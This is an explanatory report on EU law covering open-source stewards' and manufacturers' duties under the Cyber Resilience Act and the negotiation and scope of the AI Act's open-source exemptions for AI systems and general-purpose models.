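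In the draft, the Commission reasonably answered that a company is the manufacturer only of the particular products it markets, and that the free and paid editions are different products. Orrick reports that the final guidance generally treats software variants as distinct products if they differ in components, configurations or enabled functions. If that is right, the double role also fits the French wording. But a court would have to accept that two almost identical bodies of code are two products. If it did not, the company could owe a manufacturer's duties for both editions and might find it cheaper to stop publishing the free one.

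### What a steward must do

A steward must be a legal person, so neither an individual nor an informal group of volunteers can be one. It must also give systematic, sustained support to specific open-source software intended for commercial activities, and ensure it remains viable. Support can mean hosting the code, running the platform where developers collaborate, governing the project or steering its development.

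Businesses can be open-source software stewards. GitHub's *What the EU's new software legislation means for developers* (2024) quotes recital 19, which includes entities that publish open-source software "in a business context". In the draft's example, a company is the steward of a JavaScript library that it publishes without monetising and uses in a product it sells.

Article 24 requires a steward to have a documented cybersecurity policy. The policy must encourage developers to build secure software and report vulnerabilities voluntarily. It must also explain how the project documents and fixes vulnerabilities, and promote sharing information about them within the open-source community. The steward may fit the policy to its legal form and organisation. The steward must cooperate with market surveillance authorities when they ask.

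A steward may also have to report problems to ENISA and to national incident response teams. How much it must report depends on what it does for the project. A foundation that hosts three projects shows the differences:

- For a web server, it employs engineers who review code and manage releases. It must report vulnerabilities in the server that it knows attackers are exploiting.
- For a database, it provides only the code repository and the keys that developers use to sign releases. It must report severe incidents on those systems that affect the database's security, such as an intruder stealing the keys, but not exploited flaws in the database.
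- For a graphics library, it looks after the brand and collects donations. It has no mandatory reports to make. The Commission's draft says it should still pass on any warning about an exploited flaw to the people who maintain the library.

The foundation needs a cybersecurity policy in all three cases, assuming it meets the definition of a steward for each project. If it also hosts a game that nobody intends for commercial use, it has no duties for the game. Companies can lend the foundation developers or pay it membership fees without becoming responsible for its software.

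Article 64(10) exempts stewards from administrative fines for any infringement of the CRA, as the European Commission confirms on its page about open source. (The same article spares small and micro businesses a fine for missing the 24-hour deadline for an early warning, according to Fermigier.) But an authority that finds a steward in breach must require it to take corrective action under Article 52(3), quoted in the *OSS Stewards Obligations Checklist* from the industry-backed Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). Because no fine backs up that order, much depends on the steward's willingness to comply. An established foundation may comply anyway, since it needs the trust of the companies that use its software.

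It remains unclear how much support an organisation must give to count as a steward. The Cybersecurity Coalition asked the Commission to exempt organisations that provide only incidental support, and reports that the final guidance does not exempt them. The words "systematically" and "on a sustained basis" in the definition of a steward suggest that they are exempt, but a company that once published a useful tool and still occasionally repairs it cannot be certain that it is.

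### Duties towards the components a manufacturer uses

No steward or manufacturer answers for the PDF library in the example above, even if thousands of products use it. Each manufacturer answers for its own product, and Article 13(5) requires manufacturers to exercise due diligence over the components they use. Using a component or contributing code to it does not make a manufacturer responsible for that component's compliance.

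Under Article 13(6), a manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component must report it to whoever makes or maintains the component and share the code or documentation for any fix it has written. The maintainer does not have to accept the fix, as Linklaters noted in its summary of the draft.

The Commission changed its guidance on this duty more than its guidance on monetisation. The Cybersecurity Coalition had worried that manufacturers would have to send fixes in a prescribed format that did not suit existing practice. According to Addleshaw Goddard, under the final version, manufacturers should follow a project's own procedure for receiving reports where it has one, particularly if early disclosure of an unpatched flaw would increase the risk. They need not report a flaw if they can confirm that the maintainer already knows about it, which should spare volunteers from receiving the same report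 from hundreds of companies. They also need not report flaws if the component has no maintainer, or if they have stopped taking updates and patches from the original project.

The last exception could leave some flaws unreported. Many companies keep a "private fork", their own copy of an open-source component, and repair it themselves. Under the guidance, such a company may find a flaw that is also in the public version and have no duty to tell its maintainers. Other users would then stay exposed until somebody else found the flaw.

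The company whose baby monitors contain a volunteer's video library must report any flaw it finds in the library to the volunteer, who owes it nothing in return. If attackers are already using the flaw against the monitors, the company must also send the authorities an early warning. It does not have to send one if the monitors never run the faulty part of the library, because the final guidance requires manufacturers to notify the authorities only if the flaw is exploitable in their own product and attackers have exploited it there.

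Thousands of manufacturers could end up making the same checks on the same library. To help them share that work, Article 25 empowers the Commission to create voluntary security attestation programmes, in which developers, users or other third parties assess whether open-source software meets some or all of the CRA's requirements. A manufacturer could then use the result in its own due diligence. The Commission had not set up a programme by 13 September 2026, when Fermigier reviewed the state of the law. The EU's Official Journal had also not listed any harmonised standards, which would give manufacturers an agreed technical way to comply with the CRA.

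### The position since 11 September 2026

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents as well as exploited vulnerabilities, including those that affect products already on the market. They do not have to report a flaw if they knew before that date that attackers were exploiting it. The reporting duty continues after a product's support period ends, according to Addleshaw Goddard.

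Stewards' reporting duties begin on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers' duties begin earlier, in September 2026, because Article 71(2) brings forward Article 14, "Reporting obligations of manufacturers". Article 14 applies to stewards only through Article 24(3), and Article 71(2) does not bring Article 24 forward. The law firm Hannes Snellman gives the same 2027 date for Article 24 in its online edition of the European Union's *Art. 24 CRA*. OpenSSF's *Guide to the EU CRA Sept 11 Deadline for Manufacturers* (2026) reaches the same conclusion and describes September as "not a new reporting deadline" for open-source projects.

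The Commission's page on reporting mentions only manufacturers when it explains what has applied since September. ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, updated on 15 October 2026, describes the agency's reporting platform as a tool for both manufacturers and stewards. This is consistent with the later date for stewards, who will need the platform once their duties begin.

Manufacturers' duty to tell maintainers about flaws in their components is in Article 13, so it also starts in December 2027. Maintainers may hear from manufacturers sooner, because a company that traces an attack to an open-source component has a strong reason to ask the component's developers for help. OpenSSF advised projects to prepare for such requests.

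Fermigier reports that when the platform opened, manufacturers had to type each report into about twenty fields by hand and could not attach files or submit reports automatically. According to OpenSSF, the platform also lacked a form for voluntary reports. The missing form matters more to open-source developers than to companies, because the Commission encourages maintainers and stewards to report voluntarily where they have no duty to do so.

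Many of the people affected knew little about the law in the months before the deadline. *Two-Thirds of Open Source Community Unaware of Cyber Resilience Act* (Muncaster, 2026) reported in June 2026 on an OpenSSF survey of manufacturers, developers and others around the world. It found that 66 percent had no familiarity with the CRA or only a slight one. In the United States and Canada, the share was 72 percent. The word "unaware" in the title is too strong, because people who are slightly familiar with a law know that it exists. The article doesn't give the number of respondents, so it is hard to judge how precise the figures are.

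Some 54 percent of survey respondents were unclear about the difference between a manufacturer and a steward, and 61 percent of non-commercial developers did not know their status under the law. Most of those developers probably have no duties, but some may give up projects unnecessarily because they do not know that. Among organisations, 51 percent said they relied passively on open-source projects for security fixes. Only 32 percent of manufacturers produced a software bill of materials, a formal list of a program's components, for all their products. A manufacturer without such a list will struggle to check its components. The survey came before the final guidance, so some of the confusion about roles may since have eased.

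OpenSSF also found that organisations maintained an average of 86 private forks, at an average labour cost of $258,000 per release cycle. It suggested that the CRA might push companies to contribute their fixes to the original projects because it would cost less. The exception for forks in the Commission's final guidance removes one legal reason to contribute fixes, but maintaining private forks still costs money.

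### Liability for damage

A company can owe compensation as well as fines for a faulty product. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software as a product. A person who suffers injury, property damage or the loss of private data because of a defect can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was negligent.

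Under Article 2(2), the directive does not apply to free and open-source software that people develop or supply non-commercially. The recitals explain commercial activity much as the CRA's do. It includes supplying software for a price, or for personal data used for more than security, compatibility or interoperability. Supply by a non-profit is, in principle, not commercial.

If a manufacturer builds non-commercial open-source software into a product, a person injured by a defect in that software can claim against the manufacturer but not the software's developer. If the flaw in the volunteer's video library let an intruder wipe a family's recordings, the family would claim against the baby monitor company. The disclaimer in the library's licence would not protect the company, because the family never agreed to it and the directive bars manufacturers from excluding liability to injured people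 by contract.

The directive has no equivalent of the steward. A foundation with a steward's duties under the CRA would normally fall within the exclusion, because it does not supply its software commercially. A company's free edition is a harder case, because the Commission treats it as non-commercial under the CRA but stated in the March draft that its guidance does not apply to other EU laws. A court hearing a damage claim would have to decide for itself whether a company that gives away one edition to sell another is acting outside the course of a commercial activity.

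## How did the AI Act gain a partial open-source exemption?

The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no rule on open source. The final law has three main exemptions. Article 2(12) exempts most openly licensed AI systems from the Act. Article 53(2) exempts providers of openly licensed general-purpose models from two documentation duties, and Article 54(6) exempts such providers based outside the EU from appointing an EU representative. Neither model exemption covers models with systemic risk.

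The European Parliament wrote an exemption for open-source components in spring 2023 but excluded large models from it. The exemption for models came only in the last days of the negotiations, in December 2023. By then, two separate campaigns had been under way for months. Open-source groups wanted lighter duties for open models, while the AI companies Mistral and Aleph Alpha opposed binding rules for any large model, open or closed.

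### The drafts of 2021 and 2022

Suppose some volunteers train a language model and publish it in a public repository, and a recruitment company builds it into a tool that ranks job applicants. The Act treats the volunteers' work as a model and the company's tool as an AI system. It classes ranking job applicants as a high-risk use.

The Commission's proposal regulated particular uses of AI, whether or not the model was open, so only the company, not the volunteers, would have had duties.

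The member states then decided to regulate general-purpose AI directly. France, which chaired the Council in the first half of 2022, circulated a draft in May whose definition of general-purpose systems included those supplied "in the form of open source software", according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*.

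The public argument about open source began with a reply to the Council's drafts. In Brookings' *The EU’s attempt to regulate open-source AI is counterproductive* (2022), the policy researcher Alex Engler objected that developers of open models would face legal liability for software they gave away. A company whose product had caused a disaster might even sue the developers of the model inside it. Engler thought the rules unnecessary, since the Act would already apply to any open model that someone used for hiring or in a dangerous product. They would also leave the technology to a few large companies and deprive researchers of models they could examine. (Brookings disclosed that Google was one of its donors.)

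Engler also criticized the two exceptions in the draft that might have helped open-source developers. One covered models used only for research, but open-source developers mostly want people to use what they build. The other covered developers who banned misuse of their model and prevented it, but developers can't prevent misuse once strangers have downloaded the weights.

The Council softened the second exception in its formal position of December 2022. Open Future's *How will the AI Act deal with open source AI systems*, by a think tank that works on open technology, lists four ways out of the rules for general-purpose AI:

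- the provider developed the system solely for research and development;
- nobody could use the system for a high-risk purpose;
- the provider had explicitly excluded high-risk uses;
- the provider was a micro, small or medium-sized enterprise.

None of them was specific to open source. The volunteers might have used the third by choosing a licence that prohibits high-risk uses, though Open Future doubted that anyone could enforce such a licence. They could not be sure that the fourth covered them, because an informal group may not count as an enterprise of any size. The Council's text mentioned open source only to confirm that the rules applied to it.

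Parliament's legal affairs committee had already proposed a different approach in its opinion of September 2022. Open-source systems would stay outside the Act until someone supplied them for payment, including payment for technical support. Most of the duties would then fall on whoever had put the system on the market. Meanwhile, a broad coalition of civil-society groups argued that the Act could not protect people from high-risk uses unless it covered general-purpose systems and set meaningful obligations for them.

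### The Parliament's exemption and its contradiction

While Parliament was working on its position, OpenAI released GPT-4, and Microsoft and Google launched AI chatbots. MEPs responded with rules for "foundation models", which they defined as models trained on broad data at scale, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks.

LAION, a German non-profit that publishes training data and models, tried to influence the Act's text with an open letter in spring 2023. Open Future's *Concerns Over the Impact of the AI Act on Open-Source R&D* (2023) reports that the signatories wanted rules that open-source researchers could reasonably comply with, requirements proportional to risk, and publicly funded computing facilities. They warned that uniform rules would leave Europe dependent on a few foreign companies.

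Two committees adopted Parliament's text on 11 May, with 771 amendments by Open Future's count, and the full Parliament approved it on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. Article 2(5e) of the adopted text, European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), exempted AI components under free and open-source licences. The exemption did not cover components that a provider placed on the market or put into service as part of a high-risk system, a prohibited system, or a system with transparency duties, such as a chatbot. The article's last sentence also excluded foundation models from the exemption.

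The FSFE (2023), which also campaigned on the CRA, welcomed a "far-reaching exemption" for non-profits and small projects, but the exemption was narrower than that suggests. Open Future's *Undermining the foundation of open source AI?* (2023) pointed out that most useful systems are either built on a foundation model or interact directly with people, and questioned whether the exemption covered anything that worked on its own.

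Foundation models had their own Article 28b, which KEI's *New EU AI legislation* reproduces. Before making such a model available on the market or putting it into service, a provider had to:

- identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, for example with the help of independent experts;
- use only datasets that had gone through suitable governance checks;
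- test the model for performance, safety and cybersecurity throughout its life;
- follow standards on energy use, and build the model so that its consumption could be measured;
- write technical documentation for companies building on the model, and keep it for ten years;
- run a quality management system;
- register the model in an EU database.

Providers of generative models had further duties, including publishing a summary of the copyrighted works in their training data. All of these duties applied even to a model "provided under free and open source licences".

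Article 28b expressly included open models, but its duties arose only when a model was placed on the market or put into service. Under Recital 12b, neither developing open-source components collaboratively nor "making them available on open repositories" should count as doing so. If that covered the volunteers' upload, they had no duties under the article.

The two can be reconciled by reading Article 28b as covering open models only when somebody supplied them commercially. Recital 12b supports this reading because it lists signs of commercial activity, such as charging for technical support, that closely follow the Commission's draft of the CRA. But the recital protected "components", a term Parliament never defined, and Article 2(5e) denied foundation models the exemption for components. A recital also cannot override an article. A cautious lawyer would have told the volunteers to assume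 that Article 28b applied.

### What the open-source groups asked for

On 26 July 2023, six organisations published a joint position paper, EleutherAI's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*. The signatories were EleutherAI, a research group that began as an online community of volunteers; LAION; Open Future; Creative Commons, the non-profit behind the copyright licences of that name; and two companies that host other people's work, GitHub and Hugging Face. They made five requests for the final negotiations:

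1. define "AI component";
2. make clear that developing open-source components together and publishing them on repositories does not bring developers under the Act;
3. set up the AI Office that Parliament wanted, and have it work with the open-source community;
4. allow limited testing in real-world conditions under the research exemption;
5. replace the uniform rules for foundation models with proportionate ones.

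Their objections to Article 28b were practical. Quality management usually requires a final product and staff who know the law, and volunteer projects tend to have neither. Volunteers often train models on computers they don't own, and only the owner can measure the energy used. It was also unclear who would keep documents for ten years if a group was not a legal entity, as was the case with EleutherAI for almost three years.

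The fourth request concerned public demonstrations. Parliament's research exemption excluded testing in real-world conditions, which might have stopped a project from putting a trial version online. The groups argued that such demonstrations let people without technical resources look for faults. To support openness in general, they cited Lensa, an app that sexualised women when it turned users' photos into glamorous portraits. A reporter was able to trace this behaviour to particular images in the training data because LAION had published the dataset.

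On the fifth request, EleutherAI and its co-signatories proposed two tiers of duties. All foundation models put into service or made available on the market, including open ones, would have baseline duties on risk assessment, data governance, documentation and transparency. Heavier duties would apply only to models supplied commercially, or put into service and above a threshold that the AI Office would set and review. The co-signatories kept the clause on independent experts in the baseline, although they complained in the same paper that it could be read as requiring costly outside auditors.

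The groups' paper "explicitly does not propose a full-fledged exemption" for open models, according to Open Future's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act* (2023). Creative Commons acknowledged in its own announcement, *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act* (2023), that open models can also make harmful uses accessible to more people.

Stability AI, the London company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, wanted more. Its paper *The AI Act should promote grassroots innovation in open models* proposed line-by-line amendments that would have resolved the contradiction in the developers' favour. Sharing a model freely would not count as making it available on the market unless done in the course of a commercial activity. Article 28b would bind only models intended for high-risk systems, and providers of those systems would have to use a compliant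 model. Developers of other models on the market would only have to make "best efforts" to follow general principles such as safety and fairness.

The amendments would have affected the volunteers much as the Commission's original proposal would have. They would also have exempted Stability AI from Article 28b whenever it released a model, even commercially, for uses that were not high-risk. The joint paper would have put a commercial release in the upper tier.

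### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and the three governments

Mistral, a Paris start-up founded in 2023, released its first open-weight model that September. Aleph Alpha, from Heidelberg, sold language models to businesses and public authorities. Coulter, Mukherjee and Foo of Reuters described both as open-source companies that had criticised European proposals to regulate the technology. The term "open-source" suits Mistral better, because Aleph Alpha's main commercial models were closed at the time.

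Mistral's best-connected advocate was Cédric O, France's minister for digital affairs until 2022, who had become an adviser to the company and a shareholder. In June 2023, he helped organise an open letter in which more than 150 European executives warned that Parliament's text would damage Europe's competitiveness. That autumn, he said the Act could kill Mistral. O and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, also sat on the French government's advisory committee on generative AI, so two of the government's advisers on AI had a financial interest in how the Act turned out.

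Until November, negotiators were making progress on graduated rules that set stricter duties for more powerful models. Then Germany, France and Italy rejected comprehensive regulation of foundation models, and talks between Parliament and the member states broke off. Taylor Wessing (2023), a law firm, attributed the three countries' opposition to pressure from their domestic AI companies and thought it could jeopardise the whole Act.

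The three governments set out their position in an informal joint paper, which several news outlets obtained around 20 November. They supported "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", according to a Reuters report in Inquirer Technology, *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). Euractiv (2023) reported that there would be no sanctions at first. According to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023), the governments opposed statutory rules for foundation models because such rules were untested.

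The plan used the word "mandatory", but according to The Decoder, the codes would bind only companies that signed up to them. An earlier idea was to bind only the largest providers, most of them American. The three governments objected that customers might then trust smaller European companies less, so their version was open to providers of every size.

Mistral denied that it had sought to block regulation. In a public statement that November, Mensch supported binding law on the safety of AI products and called voluntary commitments nearly worthless, but objected to regulating the models underlying those products. Mensch argued that governments ban malware but do not regulate the programming language C just because someone could write malware in it. Mistral did not oppose the Act as a whole, but it did want the binding rules on foundation models removed, and those were the rules in dispute.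 Thierry Breton, the commissioner in charge of the Act, said the company was defending its business and not the public interest.

The criticism grew sharper on 26 February 2024, when Microsoft announced a partnership with Mistral and a €15 million investment. That day, Mistral also launched its most capable model without publishing the weights. Parliament had not yet held its final vote on the Act. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green MEP who had worked on the law, said the talk of European champions now looked like a front for American technology companies.

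France had defended lighter rules as a way to build European rivals to the American companies. That argument was harder to make once Mistral, the leading rival, had taken money from Microsoft and kept its best model closed. The timing doesn't show that Microsoft was behind Mistral's lobbying in 2023.

### The case for binding open models

Parliament gave its reasons in recital 60g. A company that builds on a foundation model has no control over how the developer made it, and MEPs wanted a "fair sharing of responsibilities" between the two. That spring, more than 50 AI experts had supported safeguards for general-purpose AI in a paper from the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York. In November, when the talks were stuck, the Mozilla Foundation said that small companies using a flawed model might be unable to fix it. On 28 November, AI experts wrote to the German government that the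 Act would be a "historic failure" if it left out foundation models.

The argument about control is weaker for open models than for closed ones. A customer who can use a model only through its developer's servers has to accept it as it is, while a customer who has the weights can test the model in detail and train it further. Even so, a start-up cannot easily find out what was in the training data, or remove a dangerous ability it doesn't know about.

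Misuse is a stronger reason to regulate open models. People who want to use a model for fraud have no reason to follow the rules for high-risk systems, so regulating only applications will not stop them. In its reply to LAION's letter, Open Future accepted that some risks of foundation models cannot be fully addressed at the application level and that developers have to deal with them during research and development.

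Much of the dispute was about whether the danger lies in the model or in what people do with it. Mensch's comparison with C assumes that the danger lies in what people do. The comparison fits a small model that does little until someone adapts it, but it fits less well when a model can already give step-by-step help with an attack, because the developer has then supplied most of what the attacker needs.

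Mozilla proposed a compromise in which the Act would set binding, tiered rules, but a small company or non-profit that released an advanced open model could apply to have some of them waived. An authority would judge each application, and a large company could not get a waiver simply by choosing an open licence.

### From the December compromise to the final text

The Commission tried to end the deadlock with a text that kept the tiers but weakened the rules overall, and the negotiators used it as their starting point. By 7 December 2023 they had provisionally agreed on rules for general-purpose models. According to a Euractiv report quoted in Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023), open-source models with public parameters would be exempt from the Act, except for its duties on copyright, the training-data summary, systemic risk and responsibilities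 along the value chain. The institutions announced a deal on the whole Act the next day.

Open Future's *A Frankenstein-like approach* (2023) quotes the compromise wording. Lawyers and officials revised that wording over the following weeks, which changed how far the exemption reaches. The member states then approved the Act on 2 February 2024, and Parliament approved it on 13 March.

| Subject | December compromise | Final law |
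|---|---|---|
| Open-source systems | Exempt unless they "are" high-risk, prohibited or subject to transparency duties | Exempt unless somebody places them on the market or puts them into service as such systems (Article 2(12)) |
| Open-source models | Exempt from the whole Act, except for listed duties | Exempt only from listed duties (Articles 53(2) and 54(6)) |
| Licence | "Free and open-source", without further description | Must also allow access, usage, modification and distribution |
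| Models with systemic risk | Systemic-risk duties remain | No exemption |

The change in the wording on systems helps developers. Under the December wording, an unfinished program for sorting job applications might have counted as a high-risk system once published, merely because of its purpose. Under the final version, someone must also market it or put it to use as a high-risk system. This is close to Parliament's June text.

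For models, the final exemption is narrower than the one negotiators agreed in December. That version exempted open models from all of the Act except a list of duties, so any duty the negotiators forgot to list would not have applied. The final law instead lists the duties that open models are exempt from. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, these are only points (a) and (b) of the first paragraph, which require technical documentation for the authorities and information for companies that build on the model. Everything else applies, including the duty in the third paragraph to cooperate with the Commission.

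This also explains why Article 54(6) exists. Providers outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative there before placing a model on the market, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The December wording would have removed that duty for open models without mentioning it. Once the exemption became a list of waived duties, this one had to be listed separately.

The final wording also makes clear that open models with systemic risk must meet the ordinary documentation duties, because the last sentence of Article 53(2) excludes them from the exception altogether. The December text had kept the systemic-risk duties for these models but had not clearly restored the documentation duties.

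Parliament had also wanted to spare open-source developers from having to help the companies that use their components. The final recital on this, *Recital 89* on the website EU AI Act, covers components "other than general-purpose AI models". An early 2024 version on the same site used the phrase "free and open licence". The final text uses "free and open-source licence", which leaves less room for licences that are open only in name.

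Under the final law, the recruitment company in the example has the duties for high-risk systems. If the volunteers' model is general-purpose and they place it on the market, they need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. They do not have to write the technical documentation unless the model poses systemic risk or their licence does not qualify for the exemption.

### Who got what

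| Request | Who made it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Define "AI component" | Joint paper | Not in the Act's definitions; recital 103 gives a description |
| Protect collaborative development and publication on repositories | Joint paper, Stability AI | Partly: under recital 103, using an open repository is not in itself monetisation |
| Create an AI Office that works with the open-source community | Joint paper | Created, but inside the Commission and not as the independent body Parliament wanted |
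| Allow limited real-world testing under the research exemption | Joint paper | Refused in the general exemption, though systems and models made solely for scientific research are outside the Act |
| Tiered duties for foundation models | Joint paper | Granted, but the tiers depend on systemic risk and not on commercial supply |
| Limit model rules to high-risk uses | Stability AI | Refused |
| No binding rules for foundation models | Mistral, Aleph Alpha, the three governments | Refused |
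| Codes of conduct without initial sanctions | The three governments | Partly: providers can use a voluntary code to show compliance, and enforcement began a year after the duties |
| Binding duties for open foundation models | Parliament, civil-society groups | Full duties for models with systemic risk, reduced duties for the rest |

The open-source groups did better than the table suggests, because the final law dropped most of what they had objected to in Article 28b. It does not require a quality management system for models or general registration. Energy use became part of the technical documentation, from which most open models are exempt. The ten-year rule remains only as a duty of the authorised representative, whom providers of most open models do not have to appoint.

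It is harder to say how much of this the groups caused. The tiers closely match their proposal, and Open Future had suggested something similar in May. But the three institutions were already discussing graduated rules in the autumn, and governments that wanted to protect their own start-ups had reason to limit the heaviest duties to a few very large models. Days after the deal, Creative Commons wrote in *EU AI Act Final Version Appears to Include Promising Changes* that the tiers were consistent with its advocacy, but it objected to basing them on an "arbitrary technical threshold" of computing power.

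The joint paper cannot account for the exemption from documentation, because the paper's signatories had listed documentation among the baseline duties for open models, reasoning that a well-run project writes it anyway. Open Future also criticised the exemption within a week of the deal. Stability AI's amendments are a closer match, because they would have made the company that uses a model responsible for obtaining the information it needs. The exemption most likely came from the November deadlock. France, Germany and Italy could not remove binding rules, but exempting open models below the systemic-risk threshold gave them a concession for companies like Mistral, whose first model was far below it. The negotiators met in private, so this is an inference.

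Mistral and Aleph Alpha had opposed regulating models, but the Act does regulate them. The partial exemption still helped Mistral, at least for the small open models it had released by then. It helped Aleph Alpha less, because the company's closed models still had to be documented.

Parliament kept binding rules for the most powerful models, whatever their licence. For open models below that level, it gave up most of Article 28b but kept the public summary of training data. In *Taxonomy to Regulation*, Arda (2024) counted both the open-source exceptions and the systemic-risk threshold, which Arda considered too high, among the gaps in the Act. A higher threshold also lets more open models qualify for the exemption.

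## Which AI models count as open source, and what are they excused from?

The AI Act has one open-source exemption for AI systems and another for general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's FAQ on the Act, a model becomes part of a system when somebody adds components such as a user interface. Volunteers who publish only the weights of a language model have released a model, but if they add a chat program that runs it, they have also released a system and need to check both exemptions.

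### Open-source AI systems

Article 2(12) exempts open-source systems from the AI Act unless they are placed on the market or put into service as high-risk systems, prohibited systems (Article 5) or systems with transparency duties (Article 50).

Article 50 covers most generative AI. The provider of a chatbot must ensure that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious. The provider of a system that generates text, images, audio or video must mark the output as artificial in a format that machines can detect. Output from tools that only help with standard editing does not need the mark. If the volunteers place their chat program on the market, they have both duties despite the open licence.

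The open-source exemption in Article 2(12) mainly covers systems that had almost no duties to begin with. The Commission sorts AI systems into four groups: prohibited, high-risk, transparency-risk and minimal-risk. Article 2(12) keeps the rules for the first three. When the Commission drafted the Act, it estimated that 85 percent of systems would fall into the last group and face no requirements. For example, the developer of an open-source spam filter is exempt from little beyond the general duty to support AI literacy among staff.

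The exemption is more useful in borderline cases. Some systems have a use on the Act's high-risk list but pose no significant risk, for example because they only prepare material for a human decision. Their providers must normally register them in an EU database, according to *EU AI Act News* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown. An open-source system of this kind does not count as high-risk, so Article 2(12) appears to remove that duty, provided the developer has judged the risk correctly.

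### Open-source models

Many models are too small or too specialised to be general-purpose, so their developers need no exemption from these rules. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the rule of thumb that a model is general-purpose if training it took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. That is about the amount of computation needed to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. A model trained with ten times as much would still fall outside the rules if it were good only at transcribing speech.

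The Commission changed the figure after a public consultation. Several of its example models were trained with less than 10^23 FLOP, but academic groups and research non-profits had trained them only for research. The Commission decided that such models were not typical of what the Act should cover.

People who adapt an open model rarely take on duties of their own. According to the European Commission, they become providers only if they use more than a third of the original training compute, and even then they only have to document their own changes. A company that gives the volunteers' model some extra training on legal documents would use far less compute than that.

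The table shows what an open-source licence changes for a provider whose model is general-purpose and does not pose systemic risk.

| Duty | Provider of an open-source model |
|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities (Article 53(1)(a)) | Excused |
| Information for companies that build the model into their systems (Article 53(1)(b)) | Excused |
| Authorised representative in the EU, for providers based elsewhere (Article 54) | Excused |
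| Policy for complying with EU copyright law (Article 53(1)(c)) | Applies |
| Public summary of the training content (Article 53(1)(d)) | Applies |
| Cooperation with the Commission and national authorities (Article 53(3)) | Applies |

The 2019 Copyright Directive lets rightsholders opt their works out of text and data mining. A provider's copyright policy must include a way to identify and respect these opt-outs, and the provider has to use state-of-the-art technology to find them. Providers write the summary by filling in a template from the AI Office.

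Both duties remain because publishing a model's weights reveals little about its training data or how the developer handled copyright. The Commission accepts openness in place of documentation only where it thinks openness supplies the information.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers who neglect these duties. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to make them comply. The later date can also apply to some new releases, because the Commission treats all versions that a provider derives from the same large initial training run as one model.

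### What the licence must allow

In paragraphs 76 to 84 of its guidelines, the Commission explains the four rights that a licence must grant under Articles 53(2) and 54(6). A provider whose licence omits even one of these rights loses the exemption. The guidelines, like the Commission's guidance on the CRA, are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

- **Access** means that anyone can obtain the model without paying. The provider may verify users for security reasons, but must not discriminate unfairly, for instance by country of origin.
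- **Usage** means that the provider will not use intellectual property rights to restrict what people do with the model, or charge them for using it.
- **Modification** means that anyone may alter the model without payment or other restrictions.
- **Distribution** means that people may pass on the model and their own versions of it, subject to limited conditions such as crediting the author.

A licence may also include share-alike ("copyleft") terms, which many software developers use to stop companies from turning shared code into closed products. If a licence has no such terms, recipients must be free to release their versions under a closed licence.

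### Which ways of earning money end the exemption

The provider must also not monetise the model. Under Recital 103 of the AI Act, technical support and other related services count as monetisation. The Commission interprets this more leniently in its guidelines, much as it later did for support contracts under the CRA.

| Treated as monetisation | Not treated as monetisation |
|---|---|
| Free use for academics, but a fee for commercial or large-scale use | Optional paid services alongside a model that anyone can use freely |
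| Support, training or maintenance that people must buy to get access | Optional support, with no duty to buy it |
| Paid services without which the model would not work | A premium version with advanced features, or paid tools and plug-ins |
| Hosting the model only on the provider's own site, with a fee or paid advertising | Transactions between microenterprises |

A company can therefore give away a small model and sell a better one, as Mistral was doing by early 2024, and keep the exemption for the small one. A model does not qualify if universities get it free but businesses have to pay for it. Selling access to a model through the company's own servers should not forfeit the exemption if people can download the same weights elsewhere at no cost, because the Commission objects only to exclusive hosting.

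The Commission's guidelines are stricter about personal data than the Act. They treat a provider who requires personal data in exchange for the model like one who charges money for it, unless the data is processed only for the model's security and brings no financial gain. Recital 103 of the Act also allows processing to improve compatibility or interoperability, in line with the 2019 directive on digital content. A provider who collected crash reports to make a model run on more kinds of hardware could rely on the recital, but might have to defend that position to the AI Office.

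### What the provider must publish

For a model to count as open source, its provider must release it under an open licence and publish its weights, details of its architecture, and usage information. The usage information must cover at least the types of input and output, the model's capabilities and limitations, and the technical means of building it into a system, such as instructions and necessary tools.

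The exemption frees a provider of an open model from the duty to give companies building on it certain information, including its architecture, inputs and outputs, instructions for use, and necessary tools and infrastructure. However, the provider must publish most of this information to qualify for the exemption. It does not have to explain where the training data came from or how it selected the data, beyond what the public summary requires.

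The exemption from preparing documentation for the authorities saves providers more work. This documentation covers the training process, evaluation results, computing resources and energy consumption. An official who downloads an open model can test what it does, but cannot reliably work out these details from the weights and has to ask the provider for them. The Commission's argument that open release already ensures transparency is therefore only partly convincing, although the provider's duty to cooperate means it cannot ignore such a request.

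For a small developer outside the EU, the most useful part of the exemption may be not having to appoint a representative. Documentation takes time, but appointing a representative means finding a person or company established in the EU that will accept a written mandate.

### Can an open licence forbid dangerous uses?

The guidelines give two answers on whether an open-source licence can restrict use. Paragraph 80 says the licence should allow use "without any restrictions" except those that ensure attribution and distribution under the same or comparable terms. But paragraph 84 lets licensors add "specific, safety-oriented terms" against uses that "would pose a significant risk to public safety, security, or fundamental rights", as long as the terms are proportionate to the risk and based on objective, non-discriminatory criteria.

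The most natural way to reconcile paragraphs 80 and 84 is to treat paragraph 84 as an exception, since its sentences on safety would otherwise have no effect. But the Commission did not write it as an exception. Paragraph 80 mentions no safety terms, and paragraph 82 cites only paragraph 80 when it refers to acceptable restrictions. A court might also give "free and open-source licence" its usual meaning among software developers, who have long rejected licences that exclude particular fields of use.

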